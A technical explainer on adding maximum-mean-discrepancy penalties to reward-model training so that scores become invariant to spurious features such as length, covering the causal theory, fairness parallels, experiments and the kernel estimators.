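# Maximum-mean-discrepancy penalties for counterfactually invariant reward models

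## Reward models, spurious features and counterfactual invariance

A reward model assigns a single score to a prompt and response. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better, then train a language model to produce responses that it scores highly. The reward model is trained on the annotators' choices but not their reasons, so it often learns to reward features that merely correlate with preferred responses, such as length or agreement with the user.

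One remedy is to add a maximum-mean-discrepancy penalty to the reward model's training loss. The penalty grows when the scores of, say, long responses follow a different distribution from the scores of short ones. The idea comes from a 2021 causal theory of text classifiers. The theory's goal is counterfactual invariance, which means that a prediction would stay the same if only the irrelevant feature had been different.

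### Learning a score from preference pairs

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, but RLHF still dominates training for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

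The data are preference pairs. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses and picks one, the chosen response y⁺; the other is the rejected response y⁻. (Some projects ask for more at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) people picked the best of four, which spread the cost of reading the prompt over several comparisons.) The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

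P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the average negative log-probability of the choices that annotators actually made:

L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) ].

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score under one prompt doesn't change it. The loss doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so any feature that helps predict the choice lowers it, whether or not that feature influenced the choice.

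The language model that trains against these scores is the policy, written π. Its usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy's starting point, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The KL term is there because the reward model is fallible: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. It restrains the exploitation without removing it. This is plain from the exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

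π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

If one response carries b points of undeserved reward, its odds against a response without them rise by a factor of e^(b/β).

### How length earns reward of its own

Suppose a reward model is trained on 1,000 preference pairs, each with one long answer and one short one. The annotators care only about correctness and always pick the correct answer, which happens to be the long one in 800 pairs. If the model can detect length but not correctness, it can only learn to give long answers a bonus b. Its average loss is −0.8 log σ(b) − 0.2 log σ(−b), which is lowest when σ(b) = 0.8, or b = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The trained model therefore scores long answers about 1.39 points higher than short ones, even though no annotator cared about length.

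A real reward model can detect quality to some extent. Suppose it can identify the correct answer in half of the pairs, and the other half has the same 80:20 split. A large weight on correctness then accounts for the first half, but the second half still fixes the length bonus at ln 4. The bonus would disappear only if the model could identify the correct answer in every pair.

More pairs with the same split do not move the estimate towards zero. Even with a million pairs, the loss still has its minimum at ln 4, so the extra data only makes the estimate more precise. Moving it towards zero would require different pairs, in which the long answer loses as often as it wins.

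Training the policy then magnifies the bonus. Suppose the starting policy gives the long answer to some prompt one time in ten. With β = 1, the bonus multiplies the odds of the long answer by 4, and its share rises to 31%. With β = 0.5, the factor is 16 and the share is 64%. With β = 0.1, the factor is 4¹⁰, over a million, and the short answer almost never appears. Actual training stops short of the exact solution, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that longer responses are over-represented among chosen ones and that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight length skew in the data.

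Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give the general form of the argument. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but in their setting its loss reduces to the same logistic regression on differences between responses. For a linear reward model with small score differences, their algebra gives weights θ that solve

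Σθ = 2μ,

where μ is the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses and Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences. In the example above, μ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and Σ = 1, so the weight on length is 1.2, not far from the exact 1.39. With several features, length can gain weight by two routes. Chosen responses may be longer on average, or length may correlate with quality, so that credit which belongs to quality leaks into length.

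Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on spurious features is "generically" nonzero, which leaves room for exceptions. Within the approximation, the two contributions to this weight cancel when annotators' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in the quality features alone and the learner has access to exactly those features. The weight is generally nonzero when choices depart from that form or when the learner has only partial access to the quality features, and partial access is hard to avoid with natural text.

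Their experiments are consistent with the claim about data. They trained a neural network on synthetic preferences and tested it on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Its accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to a companion post, *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*.

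Evidence from natural preference data is messier. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two responses had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to add structure and little else, and reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of cases. People who judged the rewritten pairs liked structure about as often as the reward models did, so the difference between the two figures is weak evidence that the models amplified the annotators' preference. Better evidence comes from averaging over five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness). On rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences, though the human figure is based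 on only 100 pairs per feature.

### The spurious variable and the counterfactual text

The spurious variable, Z, is a feature that the analyst thinks should not affect the score. It may be numeric, such as a word count, or binary, such as whether the response opens with an agreeing phrase or contains a certain demographic term. Whether a feature is spurious is a judgement about the task and cannot be determined from the data. Length is hard to classify, for example, because some prompts call for a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of suppressing length bias lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

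The formal treatment begins with Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They studied "stress tests" for text classifiers, in which a tester replaces, for example, "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same. They defined passing such a test in causal terms, derived consequences measurable in ordinary data, and trained classifiers with a penalty that enforces those consequences.

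Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They added the penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss, called the resulting model a causal reward model (CRM), and trained policies against it. Their experiments cover sycophancy, length, demographic discrimination, and "concept" bias, in which a classifier learns to associate a topic such as food with positive reviews.

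Write T for a prompt together with its response. T(z) is the text that would have been seen had Z been z, with all else left as it was. If Z is word count and T is an actual 100-word answer, then T(100) is that answer, and T(50) is the answer that would have stood in its place had it been 50 words long: same prompt, same writer, same knowledge of the subject. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

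r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) for all z and z'.

This means that a text gets the same score as every version of it that differs only through Z. In the example of the 1,000 pairs, this requires b = 0.

"All else" excludes the effects of Z, which change along with it. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. If Z is the reviewer's sentiment, the added detail is one of its effects, so a predictor that is invariant to Z may not use it. Similarly, an answer cut from 100 words to 50 may lose padding or a step of the explanation, but a reward model that is invariant to length must give both versions the same reward in either case.

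The condition must also hold for each text, so it is stricter than requiring an average effect of zero, where the average effect for a binary Z is E[r(T(1)) − r(T(0))]. Suppose a reward model added a point for an agreeing phrase under half of the prompts and subtracted a point under the other half. Its average effect would be zero, but it would violate the condition on every prompt.

### The missing twin

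Nobody can check the definition directly, because it compares texts of which only one exists. A dataset holds the 100-word answer. It does not hold the 50-word twin, and Wang and colleagues note how hard such a twin would be to make. Statisticians know this as the fundamental problem of causal inference: each unit shows its outcome under one condition only. (There are easy cases. Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen response with 80% probability and the rejected one otherwise, and there the twin is the same response without the phrase. But this works because the experimenters put Z into the text themselves.)

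A language model could write the counterfactual twins, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can also change features it was meant to leave alone. The researchers took film reviews, added typing errors to those that began with a vowel, and had GPT-4o rewrite each review so as to change only whether it began with a vowel. One misspelt review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it. The score rose because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, not because the opening had changed. When the researchers had the review rewritten again to restore its original opening, the score stayed at −5.6.

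Their method therefore compares each rewritten text with a second rewrite of that text, so that side effects common to both cancel. This assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their influence on the score simply adds to the feature's. Even then, the method measures only an average effect, so it can show that a reward model depends on Z but cannot prove that it doesn't.

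Reber and colleagues also found that simply comparing the scores of long and short responses gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than their method did. Some of the apparent length bias in reward models may therefore come from other differences between long and short responses in the evaluation data.

### A penalty that needs only labels

Veitch and colleagues avoid the need for counterfactual texts. If a predictor is counterfactually invariant, then under certain assumptions about how the data arose, its outputs must be statistically independent of Z, either overall or among examples with the same label. One can estimate this independence from groups of real texts, so training requires only a value of Z for each example. That value comes from a word count if Z is length, a string search if Z is an agreeing phrase, and a search against a list if Z is the presence of demographic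 terms.

The penalised loss for a reward model is then

Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (distance between the score distributions at different values of Z),

where the penalty weight λ sets how much the distance counts against fitting the preferences, and the distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which one can compute from samples.

Makar, Packer and colleagues proposed a similar penalty the same year in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), which shares an author, Alexander D'Amour, with the other 2021 paper. They considered cases such as an image classifier that identifies the foreground object by its background. They used background labels, available only during training, to penalise the MMD between the classifier's internal representations of images with different backgrounds. They also reweighted the training data so that object and background became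 independent, and proved that without this step the penalty could bias the classifier. Wang and colleagues' loss does not include this reweighting.

The penalty compares groups rather than twins, so it enforces independence from Z, which under the assumptions is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a fundamental limit of observational data. The penalty also relies on the same comparison that was misleading in the length example, between long and short responses that may also differ in quality. Whether equal score distributions are the right target therefore depends on why Z and the preferences are associated.

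## What counterfactual invariance implies for observed data

The two independence conditions, one across all examples and the other among examples with the same label, apply to different kinds of data. Enforcing the wrong one can penalise a predictor that is already invariant. Veitch and colleagues derived both conditions for a classifier f that predicts a label Y from a text T, for example whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Applying them to preference pairs, where the label belongs to a comparison of two texts, requires a further argument.

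### Three parts of a text

The derivation begins by dividing the information in a text according to its causal links with Z and Y:

- The unaffected part, T₀, is everything that Z does not influence. It may be linked to the label.
- The irrelevant part may depend on Z but has no causal link to the label.
- The entangled part has causal links to both.

Suppose Z is the sentiment of a product review and Y is its helpfulness. The review's topic could belong to T₀, the choice between "great" and "bad" could belong to the irrelevant part, and an enthusiastic reviewer's extra detail could belong to the entangled part. Nobody has to locate these parts in the wording, because Veitch and colleagues define T₀ abstractly, as the information such that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it is a function of T₀. They prove that T₀ exists if Z is discrete.

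The label can stand at either end of the causal chain. Readers vote on a review after reading it, so there the text causes the label:

T₀ → Y, Z → entangled part → Y, Z → irrelevant part.

A film critic, on the other hand, forms a verdict and then writes a review to explain it. If Y is the star rating and Z is the film's genre, the label causes the text:

Y → T₀, Y → entangled part ← Z, Z → irrelevant part.

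This second graph is "anti-causal", because the classifier predicts a cause from its effect.

In both graphs, Y and Z may also be associated for two reasons outside the text. One is confounding, where a common cause U influences both. If books attract positive reviews, and book buyers also tend to vote reviews helpful, then product type links sentiment to helpfulness. The other is selection, where an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Y and Z. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then be associated with high ratings in the dataset even if it isn't among films in general.

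Under either mechanism, a classifier can predict Y better by using the irrelevant part of the text, because that part reveals Z. Veitch and colleagues call the association "purely spurious" if the rest of the text carries no further information about Y once T₀ and Z are known.

### Reading the independences off the graphs

An invariant predictor is a function of T₀, so if T₀ is independent of Z, or independent of Z given Y, the predictor's output is too. We can check whether either independence holds in each graph using d-separation, the standard rules for causal graphs. Two variables with a common cause, or with a chain of causes between them, are dependent until we condition on the variable in the middle. Two causes of a common effect are independent until we condition on the effect or something it influences. For example, if rain and a sprinkler operate independently, knowing whether it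 rained doesn't help predict whether the sprinkler ran. But once we know the lawn is wet, learning that it didn't rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler ran.

Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives three cases:

| Causal direction | Source of the Y–Z association | What invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding, selection or both | f(T) ⟂ Z given Y |
| Text causes label | Possibly confounding, no selection | f(T) ⟂ Z |
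| Text causes label | Possibly selection, no confounding, purely spurious | f(T) ⟂ Z given Y |

When the label Y causes the text, every open path from Z to T₀ runs through Y. Conditioning on Y blocks all of these paths, whether Y and Z are associated through confounding or selection. Without conditioning on Y, T₀ generally depends on Z, because T₀ depends on the label and the label is associated with Z.

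When the text causes the label and there is no selection, Y is a common effect of T₀ on one side and of the confounder and the entangled part on the other. T₀ and Z are independent, but would become dependent if we conditioned on Y.

Selection makes T₀ and Z dependent, because inclusion in the dataset is an effect of Y, so looking only at included examples partly fixes Y. Fully fixing Y removes the dependence, provided that Y is not also a common effect of T₀ and something linked to Z. The third case therefore excludes confounding and requires a purely spurious association.

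Enforcing the wrong condition can penalise an invariant predictor. Suppose 80% of romance reviews are favourable but only 20% of horror reviews are, and a classifier recovers each critic's verdict perfectly from T₀. Its outputs are favourable for 80% of romance reviews and 20% of horror reviews, so marginal matching, which compares all outputs across the two genres, would penalise it heavily. Yet among reviews with the same verdict, its outputs do not vary with genre.

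Now suppose that every book review is positive and gets voted helpful, whether or not it is detailed. Reviews of other products are all negative, and readers vote them helpful only if they are detailed. Half the reviews in each group are detailed. A classifier that scores detail alone has the same output distribution for positive and negative reviews. But among helpful reviews, half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are detailed. Conditional matching, which compares outputs within each label, would therefore penalise this classifier even though it is invariant.

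*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) proves a general version of the first example. In its anti-causal setting, the best predictor whose error does not change when the Y–Z association does is marginally independent of Z only when the training data have no such association. Enforcing marginal independence therefore makes the predictor less accurate than it needs to be.

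The right condition also depends on the dataset. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that any method with one fixed independence constraint fails on some kind of shift. They also show that analysts generally cannot tell from data alone whether an association comes from confounding, selection or a direct effect of the label, so they have to supply that knowledge themselves. In one of the paper's tests, the colour of handwritten digits correlated with the label. Penalties that matched data sources rather than colours left accuracy at about 30%, the same as with no penalty, while the constraint derived from the causal graph raised it to 70.4%.

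### The parallel with fairness

Researchers on algorithmic fairness already had names for these conditions. If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Marginal independence is demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Independence given Y is equalised odds, which requires this only among people with the same true outcome. For a lender, demographic parity means approving the same share of applicants in each group. Equalised odds means approving the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would not.

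Demographic parity and equalised odds usually conflict when the outcome is associated with the group. Veitch and colleagues suggest choosing between them by taking counterfactual fairness as the basic requirement and using whichever group criterion it implies under the causal graph. They leave open whether this is ethically sound.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend the correspondence to calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same distribution of outcomes in every group. They simulated three kinds of bias in an income dataset and measured a counterfactually fair predictor against all three criteria. The gap between groups was at most 0.004 on the criterion that matched the bias and between 0.08 and 0.82 on the others.

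### What invariance guarantees when the association changes

Removing the influence of a spurious variable should help when its association with the label changes, and Veitch and colleagues give conditions under which it does. They consider training and target data that share a causal graph and an overall distribution of Y, and differ only in the confounder's distribution or the selection rule. For example, books might be rare in the training data but common in use.

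Their Theorem 4.2 states that, of all counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest error on the training data also has the lowest error on the target data. No target data are needed to find it. The result holds for squared error and cross-entropy loss under any of three conditions:

- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
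- The text causes the label, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the label is a sum of separate contributions from T₀, the confounder and noise.

Under the first condition, the best invariant predictor depends on P(Y | T₀), which by Bayes' rule depends only on P(T₀ | Y) and P(Y). P(Y) is the same in both datasets by assumption. P(T₀ | Y) is also the same, because the confounder and the selection rule are linked to T₀ only through Y. The third condition requires a sum because a confounder could otherwise change what T₀ contributes. If detail makes a clothing review helpful but not a book review, the value of detail depends on the mix of products, and one cannot learn its value in another mix from the training data.

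The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. Theorem 4.4 concerns whether the best of them also has the best worst-case performance of all predictors across the target distributions that the assumptions allow. In general it doesn't. In an anti-causal example, suppose Y and Z are each 0 or 1 and the text shows only whether both are 1. A text showing that both are 1 establishes that Y is 1, however Y and Z are associated. But Z affects this signal, so an invariant predictor can't depend on it and must give every text the same output.

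The two predictors are the same if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another. But both theorems assume exact invariance, and a matching penalty enforces only a condition that follows from it.

### Identical distributions, reversed scores

Let q be the quality of a response, taking the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and let Z be 0 or 1 independently of q. Suppose a reward model scores the response q when Z = 0 and −q when Z = 1. The five scores occur equally often in both groups, so the MMD between the two score distributions is zero. Yet changing Z reverses the sign of every score. The best response drops from 2 to −2 when Z changes from 0 to 1, and the average absolute change across responses is 2.4 points. The MMD is also zero for any other quality distribution that is symmetric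 around zero.

Matching score distributions does not guarantee invariance, partly because it ignores which response has which score. Veitch and colleagues also point out that f(T) can be independent of Z even though Z affects f(T), for example when the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text.

In practice the preference loss would rule out this reward model, which ranks half of the responses backwards. Conditional matching would also detect it, because if annotators choose responses with positive q, the chosen responses score above zero when Z = 0 and below zero when Z = 1. But both can miss a subtler reversal. Suppose that annotators like formality in short answers and dislike it just as much in long ones, and that formality is symmetric around zero and unrelated to quality and length. A reward model that learns exactly these preferences fits the data as well as possible. Its scores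 have the same distribution at both lengths among all responses, among chosen ones and among rejected ones. Yet lengthening a formal answer without changing its quality or formality would lower its score.

Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independences puts any lower bound on the probability that a prediction stays the same when Z changes. Their proof builds on a simple model in which Z and the prediction are both binary, and each individual belongs to one of four types: always 0, always 1, same as Z, or opposite to Z. Suppose that half of the predictions are 1 at each value of Z. The population might consist entirely of the two constant types, in which case changing Z never changes a prediction, or it might be an even mixture of the other two, in which case changing Z always does. The observed data would be the same in both cases.

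Silva (2024) gives a continuous version in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. The paper responds to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, in which Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva takes a normally distributed measurement and standardises it within each group, so that the scores have the same distribution in both. How a person's score would change if their group changed depends on the correlation ρ between their measurements in the two groups. The score stays the same if ρ = 1, reverses sign if ρ = −1, and is unrelated to the old score if ρ = 0. No data can determine ρ, because nobody observes both measurements for the same person.

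Anthis and Veitch prove equivalences between counterfactual fairness and group criteria, but they assume "faithfulness", which means that no causal effects cancel exactly. This assumption is often reasonable about nature but harder to defend for a model trained with a matching penalty, because cancellation is one way to make the penalty small. Silva likewise describes a predictor built to satisfy demographic parity as akin to an unfaithful distribution.

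### What it would take to close the gap

Independence does establish a weaker form of invariance. Fawkes and Evans show that if a set of variables accounts for all confounding between Z and the prediction, and the prediction is independent of Z given those variables, then changing Z leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged within each group the variables define. *DISCO* (2025) shows that in anti-causal models, independence given the label makes certain group-level counterfactual effects zero. The sign-reversing reward model satisfies this weaker invariance because reversing every score leaves the distribution unchanged.

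Exact invariance may also be very restrictive. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by Z. If Z affects every input, only constant functions are invariant. So if length affects every feature of a response, an invariant reward model can use only the prompt and cannot rank responses to it. However, "almost all" refers to models drawn at random from a parameter space, and real text may not resemble a random draw. The theorem also does not rule out scores that change very little when Z changes.

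Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, look for a sufficient condition. They too require only equality in distribution, but within much finer groups, defined by everything observed about an individual. They also assume that the observed variables determine the hidden factors behind each example, so that its counterfactual has only one possible value. This excludes Silva's unknown ρ. They acknowledge that the assumption is untestable, but argue that any method that guarantees invariance from observed data needs one at least as strong.

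When the text causes the label, the penalty pushes predictions towards independence from Z and the text jointly. Only a constant function of the text can achieve that exactly, so choosing the penalty weight means trading invariance against accuracy.

Quinzan and colleagues compared their method with that of Veitch and colleagues in two simulated setups where the true counterfactuals were known. Both setups had an unobserved confounder, which violated the newer method's assumptions. The newer method's stronger guarantee brought little practical advantage in these simulations. When the inputs caused the label, the two methods were equally invariant and had nearly equal errors. In the anti-causal setup, with the larger of two penalty weights, the variance of predictions across counterfactual values of Z was 1.48 for the newer method and 1.88 for the older one, but the newer method's squared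 error was almost 40% higher.

### Experiments with BERT

Veitch and colleagues tested how much enforcing the necessary conditions makes a model counterfactually invariant in practice. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, with either a marginal or a conditional MMD penalty, using a range of penalty weights, and measured how much its predictions changed when they altered the texts.

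Their cleanest test used a planted feature. They took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, gave each a label Y for whether it had four or five stars, and assigned Z by coin flip. They then added a suffix to common words, turning "the" into "thexxxxx", for example, if Z was 1, and using a different suffix if Z was 0. They resampled the reviews so that Y and Z agreed only 30% of the time, which left 13,315 for training. Swapping the suffixes gave the exact counterfactual of every test review.

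A reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the graph is anti-causal and the theory favours conditional matching. With that penalty, the share of reviews whose predicted label flipped after the swap fell to 1.4%, with little loss of accuracy. The best figure for marginal matching was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties made accuracy very low. The gap between independence and invariance was therefore small in this case. But the feature was unusually easy to isolate, because Z affected only the suffixes and the rest of the review could still be used to predict the rating.

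The researchers then used the natural wording of the reviews, with the star rating as a proxy for sentiment (Z). In one task, the label was whether readers found the review helpful, which the text causes. In the other, it was whether the product was tagged "Clothing", which influences the text. To associate the labels with sentiment, they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews in the helpfulness task and selected a subset of reviews in the clothing task. For the stress test, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

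In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swapped adjectives. In the clothing task, marginal matching made them more sensitive than no penalty did, so a mismatched penalty can do harm as well as waste information. The adjective swaps only roughly approximate true counterfactuals, because a reviewer with the opposite opinion would have changed more than a few adjectives.

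The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed, but it reduced accuracy somewhat on data like the training set. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the association reversed. Sentiment and helpfulness agreed in 30% of training examples. When they agreed in 80% of test examples, the helpfulness classifier trained without a penalty did worse than chance.

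The final experiment used a naturally occurring correlation. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators wrote a second sentence to contradict the first, follow from it or be neutral. Contradictions often contain a negation such as "not", so classifiers learn to treat negation as evidence of contradiction. The researchers set Z to the presence of a negation word and measured accuracy in the worst of the groups formed by label and Z. Conditional matching, the right choice for this anti-causal task, substantially improved worst-group accuracy and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. Marginal matching did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the penalty weight was too large, the classifier gave every pair the same label. This satisfies any matching condition but reduces worst-group accuracy to zero.

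### When the unaffected part is correlated with Z

The main limitation that Veitch and colleagues acknowledge is that both graphs assume T₀ is statistically independent of Z, apart from the links through Y. This assumption can fail even if Z has no effect on T₀, because the two may share a common cause. Veitch and colleagues warn that the penalty will then discard more information than it should.

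Marginal matching could introduce a length bias where there was none. Suppose that length has no effect on quality, but skilled writers give shorter answers. Quality averages 1 point for short answers and 0 for long ones, with the same spread. A reward model that scores only quality is counterfactually invariant to length, yet marginal matching penalises it because short answers score higher. A reward model that scores quality and adds 1 point to long answers would avoid the penalty, even though it scores a long answer 1 point higher than a short version of the same answer.

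If T₀ and Z are associated because both influenced which examples entered the dataset, Anthis and Veitch's analysis suggests enforcing calibration rather than demographic parity or equalised odds. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives an anti-causal example in which an additional spurious variable is correlated with both Y and Z but is not penalised. Conditional matching on Z then gives a predictor that is neither optimal nor stable when the associations change.

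Instead of adding a penalty, one can balance the data so that Y and Z are no longer associated. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared the two approaches on clinical notes and hate speech, with the data's source as Z. They reversed the association between source and label at test time. Accuracy in the worst group, averaged over three datasets, was 0.57 with no correction, 0.58 with an MMD penalty and 0.65 after discarding examples to balance the data. The standard MMD method in such benchmarks uses marginal matching, whereas the theory calls for conditional matching here, so these results do not directly test the theorem. But an adversarial method that conditions on the label reached only 0.56.

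Balancing has drawbacks of its own when the text causes the label. Schrouff and colleagues repeated the planted-token design with helpfulness votes as the label. Balancing the tokens against the votes raised worst-group accuracy from 0.09 to 0.40 on data without the association, but accuracy on the training distribution was 0.57, compared with 0.66 for a model trained with balanced classes alone. They advise against balancing the data before applying marginal matching in this setting. Balancing selects examples by Y and Z together, so T₀ comes to depend on Z, which removes the independence that the penalty relies on.

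## How maximum mean discrepancy compares two distributions

A matching penalty needs a single number that measures how far apart two score distributions are. For training, we must be able to estimate this number from a batch of scores, and it must change smoothly with the scores so that gradient descent can reduce it. The difference between the two average scores meets both requirements but misses every other difference between the distributions. For example, long and short responses could have the same average score even though the long ones received far more of the highest scores. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the score instead of the score alone.

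### The largest difference in means

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the MMD between two distributions P and Q as

MMD(P, Q) = sup over f in F of ( E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] ),

where X follows P, Y follows Q, F is a class of functions, and "sup" means the largest value that any f in F reaches or approaches. Here X could be the score of a short response and Y the score of a long one. If F held only the function f(x) = x and its negative, the MMD would be the absolute difference in average score. A function that is large for extreme scores and small for middling ones would reveal a difference in spread.

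If F contained every continuous function with values between −1 and 1, the MMD would be zero only for identical distributions, but it would be useless for comparing samples. If the short-response and long-response samples had no score in common, some function in F would equal 1 at every observed short-response score and −1 at every observed long-response score, so the samples would appear as different as possible.

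Gretton and colleagues therefore limit F to smooth functions, and a kernel determines how smooth. A kernel k(a, b) measures how similar two values are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical scores, 0.61 for scores one bandwidth σ apart, and 0.14 for scores two bandwidths apart. The functions in F are sums of such bumps, centred on various scores, with a cap on a norm that grows as the function becomes taller or steeper. (Formally, F is the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)

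The function that attains the maximum is the witness function. Up to a constant factor, it is

w(t) = E[k(X, t)] − E[k(Y, t)],

which is positive where scores from P are more concentrated and negative where scores from Q are. Gretton and colleagues illustrate it with a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so the witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails and positive in between. The MMD is above zero even though the means and variances agree.

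### The kernel formula

Because the witness function is known, computing the MMD requires no search over functions. Its square is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity across groups. If both groups have the same distribution, a short response's score is on average as similar to a long response's score as to another short one's, and the terms cancel.

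Whether an MMD of zero implies equal distributions depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel k(a, b) = ab, the squared MMD is the squared difference in means. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, the MMD also reflects differences in variance, but it is zero for distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ only in the weight of their tails. Kernels for which zero implies equality are called characteristic. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, and so is the Laplace kernel, exp(−|a − b| / ℓ). Even with a characteristic kernel, the MMD between different distributions can be very small, and a very small value has little effect on training.

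Two common estimates of the squared MMD use m scores from one group and n from the other. The biased estimate averages the kernel over all pairs, including each score paired with itself, while the unbiased estimate leaves those self-pairings out. Both take time proportional to (m + n)². A batch of 1,024 scores needs about a million kernel values, which take very little compute compared with running a language model on 1,024 responses.

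### A worked example

Suppose a batch has two short responses that score 0 and 1, and two long ones that score 1 and 2. With σ = 1, the kernel is 1 for equal scores, 0.607 for scores one point apart and 0.135 for scores two points apart.

- Within each group, the average over all four ordered pairs is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607) / 4 = 0.803. Without self-pairs it is 0.607.
- Across groups, the average is (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607) / 4 = 0.587.
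- The biased estimate is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.43.
- The unbiased estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.04.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 11, entirely because of the self-pairs. In general, the biased estimate exceeds the unbiased one by

(1 − A) / m + (1 − B) / n,

where A and B are the average similarities between different scores within each group. This excess shrinks as the groups grow, but it can dominate when they are small. Suppose both groups come from the same standard normal distribution, so that the true MMD is zero. With σ = 1, the biased estimate averages 0.11 for groups of eight and 0.002 for groups of 512. For comparison, if one distribution really were half a standard deviation higher than the other, the true squared MMD would be 0.05.

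The excess also affects training because it falls as scores within a group move closer together. Minimising the biased estimate therefore compresses each group's scores even when the two distributions already match. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) prove in *Metrizing Fairness* that the gradient of a squared-MMD penalty can be estimated without bias from small random batches. Using these batches introduces bias into the prediction loss, so the paper also derives a correction for it.

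An unbiased estimate can be negative. If the scores in each group were exactly 0 and 1, the estimate would be −0.39, because two independent samples would rarely match so closely. Gradient descent still works when the estimate is negative, but a negative estimate has no real square root.

Now keep the same scores but set σ = 10. The biased estimate drops from 0.43 to 0.01. When σ is much larger than the distances between scores, the kernel is close to 1 − (a − b)² / 2σ², and substituting this into the formula leaves

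MMD² ≈ (difference in means)² / σ².

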